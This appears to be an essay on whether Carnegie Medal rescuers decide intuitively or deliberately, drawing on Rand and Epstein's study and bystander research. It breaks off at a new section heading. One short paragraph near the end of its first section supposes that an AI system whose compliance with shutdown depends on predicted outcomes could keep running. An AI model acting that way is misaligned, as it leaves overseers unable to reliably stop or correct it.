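# Intuitive and Deliberative Decisions in Heroic Self-Sacrifice

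## What heroic self-sacrifice is, and two questions about how it is decided

Heroic self-sacrifice means voluntarily accepting a serious risk of death, or certain death, to save someone else. Majiah Washington, an 18-year-old assistant daycare teacher in Portland, Oregon, took such a risk on 17 January 2024. Freezing rain had iced the city, and a falling branch had pulled a power line down onto a parked car and the street. A man carrying his nine-month-old son slipped down a driveway onto the line, and the current killed him. The boy's mother fell beside him and died the same way, and so did her 15-year-old brother when he came out to her. Washington had called an emergency dispatcher, who told her that help was coming and that she should not endanger herself. She slid down the driveway, braced her hands against the father's body, lifted the baby off his chest and carried him back up. Neither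 Washington nor the baby was hurt.

The account comes from the Carnegie Hero Fund (2025), a private foundation in Pittsburgh that gives a medal to civilians who risk their lives for others. Its investigators describe what Washington did but not her reasoning. Many rescuers, when asked, say they did not reason at all. Thomas Wentling, the Fund's chair, estimates that he has read about 2,900 cases in 34 years on its board, and he reports that medallists always give some version of "I just saw… and went…".

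That answer leaves two things unclear. The first is how fast the rescuer decided, and whether they weighed anything before moving. The second is whether the decision depended on the outcome, so that the rescuer would have stayed put if going could not have helped. Everyday speech doesn't separate the two, since "I didn't think" can mean "I was quick" or "I had no aim in mind".

### Who receives the Carnegie Medal

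Andrew Carnegie, the steel industrialist, set up the Fund in 1904 after a mine disaster at Harwick, near Pittsburgh, killed 181 people, including two men who had gone in to rescue others. Psychologists have used the Fund's medallists as a sample of people who actually risked death, so its rules determine who is in that sample.

According to the Carnegie Hero Fund's *Award Consideration Process*, the Carnegie Medal is for civilians who knowingly and voluntarily ran an extraordinary risk of death or serious injury while saving or trying to save another person. The rescuer must believe that the victim will die without help, and no outside factor may have impaired the rescuer's judgement of the danger. Anyone who caused the emergency, deliberately or through negligence, is ineligible. The act must take place in the United States, Canada or their waters, and must be reported to the Fund within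 two years, with conclusive evidence.

The Fund gives its medal only when it is satisfied that the rescuer saw the risk. So a medallist who says "I didn't think" may not have weighed the risk, but did notice it.

The Carnegie Medal's current rules admit people with a professional or other responsibility for the victim's safety if they went beyond the line of duty, although *Risking Your Life without a Second Thought* (Rand and Epstein, 2014) described the medal as closed to them. *Hero Fund recognizes 18 people with Carnegie Medal for Heroism* (Phraner, 2026), the Fund's announcement of its March 2026 medals, includes one for Jason Leary, an on-duty police lieutenant in North Carolina who jumped into a flooded ravine in uniform and boots after a woman swept away by the current. Another went to Matthew Atchley, who drowned while trying to reach his 14-year-old son in a lake. An explanation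 that fits people doing an extreme version of their job or saving their own children may not fit someone who dies for a stranger.

The latest Carnegie Medal announcement, which MyNewsLA's *Stanton Man Posthumously Awarded Carnegie Medal for Heroism* (2026) covered on 21 September 2026, added 16 medallists, five of whom had died. It brought the total since 1904 to 10,597, according to the Carnegie Hero Fund's *Latest Award Announcements*. The most recent exact figure for deaths is from the end of 2024, when 2,139 of 10,476 medals (20.4 per cent) had gone to people who died in the attempt. The share was similar in 2025, at 15 of 69, according to the Carnegie Hero Fund's *Year in Review*.

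The death rate of one in five applies to medallists, not to everyone who attempts a rescue. The Fund receives about 800 nominations a year and awards medals to roughly 11 per cent of them. It chooses partly by how dangerous the rescue was, which probably raises the share of deaths. Rescues that nobody reports are not counted. Phraner's *Moments of courage, now measurable* describes a joint project with the University of Pittsburgh to digitise the Fund's archive, including more than 90,000 nominations that did not lead to a medal, which may make a better comparison possible.

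### Risking death and accepting certain death

Washington could hope to come back with the baby, but a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to shield his comrades can hardly hope to survive. People ordinarily call both of them heroes. Kraft-Todd and Rand (2019), in *Rare and Costly Prosocial Behaviors Are Perceived as Heroic*, asked 102 people online to name real acts of heroism and reduced the answers to a list of 80. The list includes entering a burning building, jumping on a grenade, "sacrificing yourself so strangers may live" and adopting an animal.

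A further 101 people then rated ten of these acts, five that nearly everyone in a separate group had called heroic and five that had split opinion. Raters saw the agreed-upon heroic acts as rarer and as requiring more personal sacrifice, but as no more beneficial to the recipients. The study is weak evidence because it was exploratory and used only ten acts and an online convenience sample. Still, it suggests that people use the word "heroic" to mark how much someone sacrificed, which does not by itself show whether that person was aiming at the benefit.

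For the person deciding, the difference between risking death and certain death is large. If *p* is the probability that the rescuer dies in the attempt, and *q* is the amount by which the attempt raises the victim's chance of living, the expected number of lives saved, counting the rescuer's own, is *q* − *p*. A swimmer who has a one-in-ten risk of drowning and raises a child's chance of survival from 20 to 80 per cent saves an expected 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 lives. Rand and Epstein likewise argue that most such rescues leave people better off in total, as long as the rescuer has a good enough chance both of saving the victim and of surviving.

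When death is certain, *p* equals 1. Since *q* cannot exceed 1, dying to save one other person can at best break even in lives, and there is a gain only if the death saves several people. Without such a gain, the sacrifice must have another reason, such as a parent caring more about a child's life than their own.

Most of the evidence on how rescuers decide concerns people who risked death, not people who chose certain death. Four in five medallists lived, the Fund admits only civilians, and rescuers who die at the scene cannot be interviewed. Even the medals for the dead seldom record a clear choice of certain death. In April 2026, Mason Marshall, a 27-year-old subcontractor in Lancaster, Ohio, passed his daughter out of an upstairs window to a police officer on a ladder. The officer urged him to climb down too, but Marshall turned back into the smoke for his fiancée and his baby son, and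 all three died. He gave up a safe way out, yet he may well have expected to return to the window with the other two. Applying what psychologists learn from surviving medallists to a soldier who throws himself on a grenade therefore requires further argument.

### Fast decisions and slow ones

Psychologists often divide mental processes into two kinds, an approach called dual-process theory. The first kind is quick and automatic, takes little effort and often involves emotion, as when someone recognises a friend's face in a crowd. The second is slow, effortful and under the person's control, as when a traveller works out whether a late train still leaves time for the connection. In the version that Rand and Epstein use, the two kinds compete to determine what a person does, and the slow kind can override the fast.

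A person makes an intuitive decision quickly, with little or no conscious weighing of options, and a deliberative decision after consciously comparing options and their consequences. Two of the rescues honored with medals in March 2026 look like clear examples, one of each. Sadia Khan saw a six-year-old being swept down the Rideau River in Ottawa and lowered herself into the water at once. Judd Bronson heard a woman calling from a hole in the ice on a Colorado pond, took off his coat, jumped a barbed-wire fence to collect three large sticks, and crawled the last 75 feet with the sticks under him to spread his weight.

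Gathering the sticks required Bronson to think about how to reach the woman, but he may have decided to go the instant he saw her. Many rescues probably follow this pattern of immediate commitment and then careful execution. Labeling the whole episode "intuitive" or "deliberative" hides the difference between the two stages.

The labels "intuitive" and "deliberative" also each cover several properties. Rand and Epstein asked members of the public to rate medallists' statements, and the raters placed them well towards the intuitive end. They told the raters that an intuitive decision is fast, automatic, emotional and effortless, made without much thought, and that a deliberative one is slow, controlled, rational and effortful, with a careful weighing of options. These properties often occur together, but they need not. A surgeon can decide quickly and calmly, and a jealous person can brood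 for weeks, though emotional throughout. The description of an intuitive decision also leaves open whether the person would have acted differently if the result had been different.

### Acts that depend on their outcome

A person chooses a goal-directed act for its expected result, and would act differently if that result, or the value they place on it, changed. A reflex is a built-in response that a cue triggers whatever the result would be. A habit is a learned response that a cue triggers even when the person no longer wants the result. All three can look identical to an observer. Telling them apart requires keeping the cue the same, changing the consequence and seeing whether the act changes too. Researchers do roughly this in laboratory tests for habit, when they make a reward worthless and check whether a practised action continues.

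Speed and dependence on the outcome can combine in any of four ways, and everyday life supplies examples of them all.

| | The act depends on its outcome | The act does not depend on its outcome |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast** | A driver brakes for a child who runs into the road, and would have steered round the child had the road been too icy to stop | A spectator flinches from a ball although a glass screen is in the way (reflex); a householder flicks the light switch during a power cut (habit) |
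| **Slow** | A couple compare two flats for a week and take the one nearer to work | A witness thinks for a week about what testifying may cost, then tells the truth whatever the verdict will be |

The driver is the important case because fast acts are easily mistaken for mindless ones. Her foot moves before she could put a reason into words, yet the movement serves a purpose. The test is whether she would brake the same way on ice, where the child is the same cue and only the effect of braking has changed. A driver who would still stamp on the pedal belongs in the cell to the right, even though nobody could tell the two drivers apart on a dry road. Driving on when a paper bag blows across the road would not show a purpose, because a reflex can also respond to a child and not to a bag.

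The witness is the converse case. She has considered the consequences at length, and then she decides on principle regardless of them. Deliberation allows a person to decide based on the consequences but does not require it, and her choice is not defective.

A trained response is one built by practice, and it can fall into more than one of the table's categories because it may or may not depend on the outcome. In October 2025, Frank LaFerrara, a 73-year-old grocery worker, saw a girl drifting out to sea in a rip current off Ocean City, New Jersey. He said in CBS News' *New Jersey man awarded heroism medal remembers saving girl's life* (2026) that he thought "I got to go" and swam out, relying on a lifeguard course he had taken about 50 years earlier. He calmed her when she climbed on top of him and pushed him under, swam parallel to the shore because nobody should swim straight in against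 a rip current, and let each wave carry them a little closer to the beach. He plainly adjusted his swimming to its results as he went. To tell whether his setting off also depended on the outcome, we would need to know what he would have done if a lifeguard had already been at her side.

The outcome in these cases also has two parts, what happens to the victim and what happens to the rescuer, and an act may depend on one and hardly at all on the other. Washington might have stayed at the top of the driveway if the baby had been dead, but gone down to a living baby at almost any danger to herself. Her act would then be goal-directed with respect to the child but would hardly depend on her own survival. It could look like a blind impulse to onlookers, because the part they find hardest to understand, her disregard for her own life, did not respond to circumstances.

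The question about outcomes also arises for artificial intelligence (AI) systems that accept shutdown, meaning that they stop without resistance or delay when an authorised person tells them to. If a system's stopping depends on the result it predicts, a different prediction could lead it to keep running, whereas a system with a fixed response to the instruction would stop whatever it predicted.

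## What Carnegie medallists say about their decisions

In 1995, Lora Shrake, a 21-year-old student, was driving through the country when she saw a 950-pound bull tossing a woman about in a pasture. She climbed through an electric fence, took a piece of pipe that a neighbour threw her, and beat the bull with it until the woman could get away. A producer for Radiolab's *I Need a Hero* (2010) asked whether she had weighed her options at the fence. She said that she had not, and that she had seen a problem and what she needed to do about it. Walter Rutkowski, then the Carnegie Hero Fund's executive director, told the programme that this is the usual answer.

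Answers like Shrake's are the main evidence that rescuers decide quickly and without deliberating. Rand and Epstein quantified a set of these answers. Their study is the one journalists and psychologists most often have in mind when they say that heroes don't think, but it supports a narrower claim.

### How raters judged the statements

Rand and Epstein wanted to know whether rescuers act at once and consider the danger only afterwards, or must first use willpower to overcome an instinct for self-preservation. They used interviews that medallists had already given to the press, because researchers cannot stage mortal danger in a laboratory. They could have surveyed people about imaginary rescues, but most respondents have never faced a real one and may be wrong about what they would do.

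The researchers listed everyone who received the medal between 17 December 1998 and 27 June 2012, searched online news for interviews, and collected direct quotations in which medallists described deciding to help. They cut as much description of the rescuers' physical actions as they could, but kept the reasons. This left 51 statements averaging 49 words. The speakers were aged 15 to 77, 82 per cent were male, and all but two were American. One of them, Christine Marty, a 21-year-old student who had saved a 69-year-old from a car in a flash flood, was thankful that she could "act and not think about it".

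For comparison, Rand and Epstein took 50 statements from an earlier experiment in which people had written about a time when either following their intuition or reasoning carefully had turned out well. Half described intuition and half deliberation. They chose statements that resembled the medallists' in form and length and that most clearly showed the intended style of decision.

They recruited 312 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and paid them 30 cents each. The raters read an explanation of the two styles with a clear example of each, then scored 16 statements drawn at random from the whole pool on a scale from 1 ("Intuitive/Fast") to 7 ("Reasoned/Slow"). Each statement received nearly 50 ratings on average.

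| | Medallists (51) | Intuitive controls (25) | Deliberative controls (25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean rating | 2.61 | 2.84 | 6.23 |
| Commonest rating | 1 (46.5% of ratings) | 1 (40.0%) | 7 (64.3%) |
| Statements averaging below the midpoint of 4 | 92.2% | 88.0% | 0% |
| Statements containing inhibitory language | 13.5% | 8.0% | 40.0% |

Raters judged the medallists slightly more intuitive than the people who had set out to describe an intuition, though the difference was small enough to be due to chance (p = 0.33). The gap between the medallists and the deliberative controls was very large, partly because the researchers had chosen controls that were clear examples of each style. The comparison shows that raters could tell the two styles apart and that they placed the medallists near the intuitive end. A harder test would have included decisions that were quick but considered, such as a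 nurse's choice of which patient to treat first.

The 92.2 per cent represents 47 of 51 statements, so raters placed the other four at the midpoint or on the deliberative side of it. The medallists' age, gender and region did not predict their ratings. Rand and Epstein do note one oddity, that the two Canadians averaged 4.4 and the 49 Americans 2.53. At least one of the four statements must have come from a Canadian, but two people are too few to support any conclusion about Canadians.

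Editing the quotations may also have affected the ratings. In a pilot study, 73 other raters read the full quotations, along with four from medallists who had not described their decision at all. The mean was 3.18, compared with 2.61 for the edited statements, and 80 per cent of the statements fell below the midpoint. Rand and Epstein call these results very similar, and both means do fall below the midpoint. But the four extra statements cannot account for the whole difference, because even if all four had scored a 7, they would have raised the mean only from 2.61 to about 2.93. The rest must come from the words that the researchers later cut, or from some difference between the two groups of raters.

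Those words described the rescuers' actions, which can take thought even when the decision to go does not. The score of 2.61 therefore applies to how medallists talked about their decision to go, not to the whole rescue.

Rand and Epstein worried that their raters might not have understood the two concepts, so they also ran the statements through Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count, a program that counts words in psychological categories. They used the category "inhibition", because most dual-process theories hold that deliberation works by holding back automatic responses. They scored each statement 1 if it contained any inhibitory language and 0 otherwise. Medallists used such language much less often than the deliberative controls (p = 0.009) and about as often as the intuitive ones (p = 0.48). The reported share of medallists' statements with inhibitory language, 13.5 per cent, fits seven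 out of 52 rather than 51, an unexplained discrepancy that doesn't affect the result.

Counting inhibitory words adds little to the ratings. Sixty per cent of the deliberative control statements contained no inhibitory language either, although the researchers had selected them as clear cases of careful reasoning. If most people who describe careful reasoning don't use such words, their absence from a medallist's 49-word statement is a poor guide to how that medallist decided.

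### Whether the rescuers had time to think

The ratings would be true but trivial if emergencies left time only for a fast decision. To check, Rand and Epstein recruited 106 more people online and showed each person ten descriptions of emergencies from the Fund's website. Participants estimated how many seconds the rescuer had before it was too late to save the victim. The researchers took the median of the roughly 21 estimates for each case.

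In 36 of the 51 cases, the median time available was at least 60 seconds. Those medallists' statements were still rated far more intuitive than the deliberative controls, as were the statements of medallists who had at least 120 seconds (17 cases, judging from the reported statistics). Across all 51 cases, the time available was not significantly related to how intuitive the statement sounded (p = 0.41). Rand and Epstein concluded that the intuitive ratings were not just a by-product of situations that forced an immediate response.

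The check is a good idea, but it relies on a weak measure of time. The people estimating the times had not been at the scene. They worked from summaries written after the event, and nobody checked their estimates against measured times. Inaccurate estimates tend to hide real relationships, so the lack of correlation between time and intuitiveness is less informative than it seems.

The participants were also estimating how much time there was to save the victim, which is longer than the time for reflection. If smoke will kill a driver in 60 seconds, and breaking the window and dragging her out takes 45, the rescuer has 15 seconds to think, but a careful participant would still answer "60". A rescuer who sees flames under a bonnet also can't tell whether the driver has a minute or ten seconds, and may reasonably go at once for that reason alone.

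At 3:19 one morning in 1999, a car hit a utility pole outside William Pennel's house in Monongahela, Pennsylvania, and caught fire. He ran out barefoot in his sweatpants and pulled the driver clear. A neighbour shouted that there were more people inside, so he went back and freed the front passenger. Then he went in a third time, with flames three feet above the roof and melting plastic dripping onto his back, and dragged out a boy from the rear seat. Pennel told Radiolab that he couldn't say he had ever thought about his own life. Even if the first dash was automatic, he had two later chances to stop, each when the danger was more visible, and a single rating on one scale can't capture that.

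### What can come between the act and the account

Rand and Epstein warned that the medallists who gave interviews, and the interviews that the press chose to publish, might not be typical, and that strong emotion might have distorted the medallists' memories. They also acknowledged assuming that an intuitive-sounding statement reflects an intuitive decision, when there could "well be a disconnect" between the two. They called for direct interviews and neurobiological research.

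The study's sample probably included only about one in twenty of the medallists from its period. The Fund awarded 94 medals in 2016, according to *Psychopathy to Altruism*, a review of research on selfishness and selflessness, and 69 in 2025. At those rates, the thirteen and a half years of the study would have produced roughly 900 to 1,300 medallists, of whom 51 supplied a usable statement. Reporters like short quotations such as "I didn't think, I just went", so a medallist who gave a long, hesitant answer or preferred not to discuss the matter had less chance of reaching the sample.

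Medallists who died, about one in five, left no account of their decisions, and what we know of their state of mind comes from other people. Peter Rosengren lost his life after going into the water to save some children, and the Carnegie Hero Fund quotes his best friend as saying that he went "without hesitation". An onlooker who sees that a man did not pause still can't tell whether he was thinking. The widow of another medallist, David Turner, told the Fund that he turned and said "I love you" before walking into a house through black smoke. She knew then that he might not come out, and it is hard to believe that he did not know it too.

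Interviewing only survivors could bias the evidence in either direction. Perhaps people who act without noticing the danger die more often, so the survivors are the more thoughtful ones. Or perhaps the dead include more people who, like Turner, saw the danger clearly and accepted it. The interviews cannot show which is true.

One way round the problem is to look at what rescuers did instead of what they said. *Mortality among drowning rescuers in China, 2013* used press reports of 225 incidents involving 416 rescuers, including the 13.3 per cent who died. Only 26.8 per cent of the rescuers took off their shoes or clothing first, and 12.1 per cent asked other people for help. About 80 per cent entered the water, while 10.8 per cent held out an object such as a pole or line and 4.3 per cent threw a float. Of the 97 who got into difficulty, 36 did so because they could not swim. Most of the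 rescuers seem to have gone straight in, which fits the medallists' accounts even though the evidence comes from a different country and a different kind of record. The evidence is still indirect, because reporters may not bother to mention shoes, and a swimmer who jumps in fully dressed may have judged, correctly, that there was no time to undress.

Modesty probably distorts the medallists' accounts more than any of this. The biologist Alexis Chaine, of France's National Center for Scientific Research, spoke to more than 100 medallists while recruiting volunteers for a study of the biology of heroism. Nearly all of them told him that anyone else would have done the same. When he told them he doubted this, most were sceptical, but they admitted that not everyone around them had responded as quickly. CTV News also noted, in its report on Rand and Epstein's study, that many rescuers insist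 they are not heroes.

Rescuers who briefly weighed the danger have a reason to leave that out of their accounts, whether or not they are modest. Saying "I saw that I might die and I went anyway" is a claim to courage, which a modest rescuer can avoid by saying "I just reacted." A rescuer who wants to be admired has a reason to say the same thing, since people tend to admire those who help without hesitating.

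The phrase "didn't think" can also refer to something other than the danger. Daryl Starnes was 70 when he climbed into a burning vehicle to reach a woman after a crash. In a statement that Rand and Epstein print among their examples, he said that he just did what he felt he needed to do, and that "You don't think about someone making that big a deal out of it." The second remark is about the fuss afterwards. The first does sound intuitive, but a hurried rater could easily take the second as further evidence of intuition.

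A rescuer's audience can also affect how they describe their decision. *Situational awareness and situational heroism* (2024) is a close reading of what two men said after they confronted the attacker Usman Khan near London Bridge in 2019. One of them, Steven Gallant, was serving a prison sentence for an earlier attack on another man. When a parole board asked him whether the two incidents were alike, he attributed the earlier one to an unhealthy belief about violence and called London Bridge "more instinctive and selfless". He may well have been right, but he was asking for early release, and the word "instinctive" helped to distinguish his actions at London Bridge from the attack that had put him in prison.

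Medallists may also forget parts of what happened. Shrake told Radiolab that she didn't remember feeling the electricity as she climbed through the fence, and she has no way of knowing whether she never felt a shock or felt one and forgot it. When the producer asked whether there had been no moment of choice, she answered, "Not that I recall". She could likewise have hesitated for a second and forgotten it.

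Shrake was looking back over 15 years. According to Rand, who discussed the study in WBUR's *The Key To Being A Hero* (2015), the medallists in his sample had spoken to the news media around the time of the rescue, so they had less time to forget. Early interviews do not remove the effect of repetition, because a story told many times tends to settle into a fixed form. Medallists answer questions from the police, reporters, relatives and the Fund's investigators, and Chaine soon found that he was far from the first to ask them for details.

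People who have been in sudden danger often say that time seemed to slow down, which makes their accounts harder to interpret. Wesley Autrey, a construction worker, was on a New York subway platform with his daughters, aged four and six, when a stranger had a seizure and fell onto the track in front of a train. Autrey recalls a voice telling him not to worry about his daughters, because he could do this. He also recalls that, just before his feet left the platform, he remembered a gun misfiring against his head years earlier and concluded that he had been spared for this purpose. That is a lot to think in the time it takes to jump. Danger may have made him think unusually fast, or some of these thoughts may have come later, under the train or in the years of retelling, and become part of how he remembers the jump. Rand and Epstein's data don't include how long the rescuers felt they had,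 so we can't use them to tell which explanation is right.

Despite these doubts, the statements are fairly good evidence that rescuers do not usually go through a long inner struggle, but they are poor evidence about anything quicker. A woman who takes two seconds on a riverbank to judge the current and her own strength before diving in would probably still tell a reporter that she just jumped in, so her statement cannot show whether she deliberated briefly or not at all. If she had argued with herself for half a minute, she would be more likely to mention it, even allowing for modesty, and very few of the 51 seem to have said anything of the kind.

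Rescuers may also weigh costs and benefits unconsciously, and so truthfully say that they weighed nothing. Orbell, writing for *The Conversation*, quoted a researcher who argued that natural selection will have made us quick to evaluate costs and benefits, particularly in situations like those our ancestors faced. Rand preferred to explain the medallists' intuitions as learned in everyday life, an idea that he and others call the social heuristics hypothesis. He accepted that the data do not directly show the role of social norms and pressure.

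### What longer interviews add

A 49-word quotation leaves little room for a mixed account, and the longer conversations on Radiolab are more mixed. Pennel said that he had not thought about his own life, but also that he kept telling himself the people in the car were somebody's children. He had thought of his own daughter, who was about 16, and hoped that someone would help her if she ever needed it. Autrey's account goes further, because he thought of his daughters, and so of what he could lose by jumping, and set that aside. The programme's hosts decided that neither Shrake nor Pennel had any idea why they acted, which seems unfair to Pennel, who had given them a reason. Even so, neither Pennel nor Autrey describes comparing options at any length, so "intuitive" is still the better label for both.

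Autrey also made a second decision, to stay on the track, and this one puzzled Rutkowski. The man on the track weighed 180 pounds and was inert, and Autrey twice lost his grip on him as the train came closer. Rutkowski could imagine himself jumping down to help, but not staying once it was clear that the man would not move in time, let alone lying on top of him between the rails while the train passed over them both, as Autrey did. An explanation of the jump does not easily account for this second decision.

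The largest collection of long interviews with medallists is *Carnegie Heroes Interviews* (1998), in the Oliner Altruism Research Archive at Cal Poly Humboldt. It contains the responses of about 140 people and runs to more than 1,000 pages, or about seven pages each. Cal Poly Humboldt also publishes a list of the attributes of various kinds of altruist. Those listed for Carnegie heroes are courage, a moral code, a sense of efficacy, religious factors, compassion, social responsibility, and internalized norms of caring. These are lasting traits that precede the emergency, and someone who has them could decide quickly or slowly once it began. Having raters score the transcripts on Rand and Epstein's seven-point scale would test whether medallists still sound as intuitive when they explain their decisions at length.

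The most recent interviews, in *Reducing the therapeutic vacuum* (2026), are with people who cared for the injured during terror attacks in the United Kingdom over the past 20 years. All had been willing to enter or stay in the danger zone, but they described making that choice in different ways. An unarmed police officer who arrived early at the London Bridge and Borough Market attack described "naturally" running towards the screaming. The researchers describe other accounts of whether to go forward or withdraw as less instinctual and more deliberative. Some people felt afraid, which made the choice harder, and one of them telephoned their father before going further in.

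These people stopped to think and still went forward. Most of them were professionals with a strong sense of vocation, unlike a typical passer-by who attempts a river rescue. The attacks also lasted long enough for a phone call, which a drowning usually does not. Research interviews about the care of casualties also invite more detail than a reporter's questions. Any of these differences could explain why these people described deliberating when so few in Rand and Epstein's sample did. The interviews show that a person can be frightened, consider withdrawing and still go in.

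Several other studies of rescuers don't ask about the decision itself. *Unraveling the personality traits of civil heroes in great disaster* (2025) interviewed 50 witnesses and helpers from the 2008 Wenchuan earthquake in China, and its findings concern character traits such as perseverance and selflessness. *Characteristics of aquatic rescues undertaken by bystanders in Australia* surveyed people who had gone to help someone in the water. Of those who answered, 203 (83.5 per cent) would do nothing differently another time, and 68 per cent said they were happy to have helped, so most had little reason to search their memories for doubt. Ten of the 40 who would change something said they would tell someone or get help.

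In the interviews, as Rand and Epstein found, civilians in sudden emergencies seldom report agonising over whether to go. The interviews do not support the stronger idea that nothing passes through a rescuer's mind. Medallists tend to give more reasons the longer they talk, and it's difficult to know whether they are remembering their original thoughts or adding new ones.

### Why rescuers alone cannot show that thinking prevents rescue

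In August 2015 the French president gave the Legion of Honour to four men who had stopped a gunman on a train to Paris. WBUR then interviewed Rand and, in its headline, told would-be heroes not to think about it. Texas Public Radio said in *On Second Thought, Maybe I Won't Save Your Life* that, given more time, many rescuers would not follow through. ScienceBlog said in *Heroes don’t deliberate before they act* that people who save strangers do so without deliberation, although it quoted Rand's more careful remark that they *report* acting first and thinking later. The research article's abstract had claimed only that extreme altruism "may be largely motivated by automatic, intuitive processes".

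In some of these conversations, Rand went beyond the article. He told WBUR that someone who stops to think about a high-stakes rescue will realise it is a bad idea. In Yale Alumni Magazine's *The right stuff*, he said that heroes go with their gut and "avoid the pull of selfish rationalization".

He may be right, but the 51 statements cannot show whether thinking prevents rescue, because they all came from people who attempted one. They show only what share of rescuers reported thinking. To test his claim, we would need to compare how often people attempt a rescue when they stop to think and when they don't, which requires information about people who saw an emergency and held back.

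An invented example shows the difference. Suppose 100 people attempt a rescue, 8 after stopping to think and 92 without, roughly the split in the ratings. Suppose also that 1,000 people in similar emergencies hold back. The table gives three possibilities for how many of those 1,000 stopped to think.

| Held back after stopping to think (of 1,000) | Rescue rate among people who stopped to think | Rescue rate among people who did not |
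|---|---|---|
| 600 | 8 of 608 (1.3%) | 92 of 492 (18.7%) |
| 80 | 8 of 88 (9.1%) | 92 of 1,012 (9.1%) |
| 20 | 8 of 28 (28.6%) | 92 of 1,072 (8.6%) |

If 600 of the people who held back had stopped to think, the headlines are right, and people who think are less likely to attempt the rescue. If 80 had, people who think are as likely to attempt it as people who don't. If only 20 had, people who think are more than three times as likely to attempt it. The rescuers are the same in all three cases, so a study of rescuers alone can't show which case is true.

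The bottom row is also plausible, because bystanders may do nothing without comparing options. They may freeze, fail to grasp what is happening, or assume that somebody else will act. While Pennel was inside the burning car, he screamed for somebody to give him a hand, and nobody would. Radiolab asked whether he had ever talked to his neighbours about it. He had not, and he guessed that he probably wouldn't like their answer. Rand and Epstein's study lacks such explanations from people who did not help.

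Interviews with such neighbours would have the problem of modesty in reverse. A man who froze may prefer to say that he judged the fire too dangerous, which would make thinking look more common among bystanders than it was. The danger would also confuse the comparison, since a worse fire gives people both more to think about and more reason to stay away. The clean way to test whether thinking prevents helping is to make some people decide quickly and give others time. Experimenters have done that with decisions about small sums of money and got mixed results, but they can't do it with emergencies like burning cars.

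*Unselfish traits and social decision-making patterns characterize six populations* (2023) tested 347 people who had performed rare acts of altruism that required personal sacrifice, including 27 Carnegie medallists, alongside a control group. The tests covered impulsive decision-making and cognitive reflection, which is roughly the habit of checking a first answer before giving it. Such tests can show whether medallists are impulsive in general, but not how any of them decided at the scene. The control group also wasn't made up of people who had faced the same emergencies and not intervened.

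Rand himself qualified the advice in the headline. He told WBUR that people must be willing to go with their gut, but that they also need a gut response that favours helping, because someone whose initial impulse is not to help is "definitely not going to help". Acting without thinking could therefore lead to rescue only in people who already have that impulse. The 51 people studied evidently had it, so we cannot learn from them how common it is among those who see someone in danger.

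## How seeing someone in danger can set off help before any weighing

Rand's advice depends on the rescuer's first impulse being to help, but we cannot tell from the medallists' statements where such an impulse would come from. Long before the Carnegie study, Jane Piliavin, John Dovidio, Samuel Gaertner and Russell Clark argued in *Emergency Intervention* (1981) that bystanders ordinarily weigh what they could lose by helping, but that some emergencies make people act before they weigh anything. They called this impulsive helping. Other researchers have since looked for its source in the way mammals care for their young and in the fear that danger arouses in the helper.

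### What bystanders weigh, and when they skip it

Piliavin and her co-authors started from arousal, the bodily agitation of watching someone suffer. According to the summary of their theory in *Standing-up against moral violations*, arousal grows with the severity of the emergency and becomes more unpleasant as it grows, so people try to reduce it. They can do this by helping the victim or walking away. They often choose the option with the smallest net burden on themselves, according to EBSCO's *Helping behavior theories*.

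A bystander who helps may face danger, delay or disgust, while one who doesn't may face guilt, blame and the continued sight of the victim's suffering. According to the book, the usual response depends on both sets of consequences.

| | Helping directly costs little | Helping directly costs a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Leaving the victim without help costs a lot** | The bystander steps in | The bystander sends for help, or decides that the situation is not so serious |
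| **Leaving the victim without help costs little** | The response depends on what people around expect | The bystander ignores the victim or leaves |

A rescue from a burning house belongs in the top right cell, where the scheme predicts a call to the fire brigade. Majiah Washington made such a call, but then went down the icy driveway. Carnegie medallists are by definition people who helped despite high risk to themselves, so weighing alone explains their actions poorly.

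A cost-benefit account better explains how ordinary passengers behave. In a study published in 1969, Irving Piliavin, Judith Rodin and Jane Piliavin had a man pretend to collapse in a New York subway carriage. Passengers helped him unprompted in 62 of 65 trials when he carried a cane, but in 19 of 38 when he smelled of drink and carried a bottle. (The Macmillan textbook chapter *Does Altruism Exist?* gives less than 20 per cent for the drunk man, which does not match the original article.) In a later version, passengers helped less often and more slowly if blood trickled from the man's mouth, even though he more clearly needed help. *Prosocial decisions in naturalistic helping scenarios are predicted by cost-benefit tradeoffs*, published in December 2025, found a similar pattern across a wide range of everyday situations. A weighted sum of benefit and cost predicted whether people would help,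 though some people were readier to help whatever the balance.

The exceptions interested Piliavin. Staub (2003), in *Spontaneous (or Impulsive) Helping*, summarises a 1976 paper in which she collected studies where people seemed to skip the weighing. She counted a study if people in at least one condition took 15 seconds or less on average to help, or if at least 85 per cent of them helped. Four circumstances, taken together, went with such results:

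- the victim was visible or clearly cried for help
- the bystander did not think the emergency was part of an experiment
- the bystander was already standing or moving
- the bystander had met the victim before.

People are also more likely to help impulsively when an emergency starts suddenly and time seems short. Staub gives the example of a passer-by who saw a boy falling from a sixth-storey window, ran over and caught him.

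Clark himself had produced some of the clearest laboratory evidence. In experiments that he and Larry Word published in 1972, students overheard a maintenance man fall in the next room. When he also cried out in agony, he got help every time, whether the students were alone or in groups. When they heard only the fall, he got help about 30 per cent of the time. But a cry is not always enough. In John Darley and Bibb Latané's experiment, participants listened over an intercom to a stranger who seemed to be having a seizure. About 85 per cent of those who thought they were the only listener went for help before his voice cut out, compared with 31 per cent of those who thought four others were listening. Macmillan's *Altruism* describes the sequence that Darley and Latané drew from such studies, in which a bystander must notice the incident, interpret it as an emergency and then take responsibility.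 The seizure experiment lacked several of Piliavin's circumstances, since the participants sat in separate rooms and could not see the victim.

Piliavin's criteria don't measure whether people weighed their options before helping. A person can compare a few options in 15 seconds, and nearly everyone may help after some thought if helping takes little effort or risk. A loud cry might lead people to help without weighing their options, or it might make the choice to help obvious. To tell these possibilities apart, an experimenter would have to keep the emergency equally clear, make helping harder or riskier, and see whether people still helped as fast and as often.

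In the three staged emergencies in *Racing to help* (2008), White participants' help to Black victims became slower and poorer, relative to their help to White victims, as the emergency became more severe. If a severe emergency set off help regardless of anything else, the victim's race should have mattered less. The researchers attributed the result to aversion. Aversion could still be an impulse, because the Piliavins' 1975 wording covered "rapid, impulsive, noncalculative irrational helping or escape behavior". But a theory that allows impulses both to help and to escape needs a way to predict which one a person will have. *Under what circumstances is helping an impulse?* (2020), which reports two studies with 170 people in total, concluded that impulsive helping depends on the person as well as on whether there is an emergency.

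### An urge derived from caring for offspring

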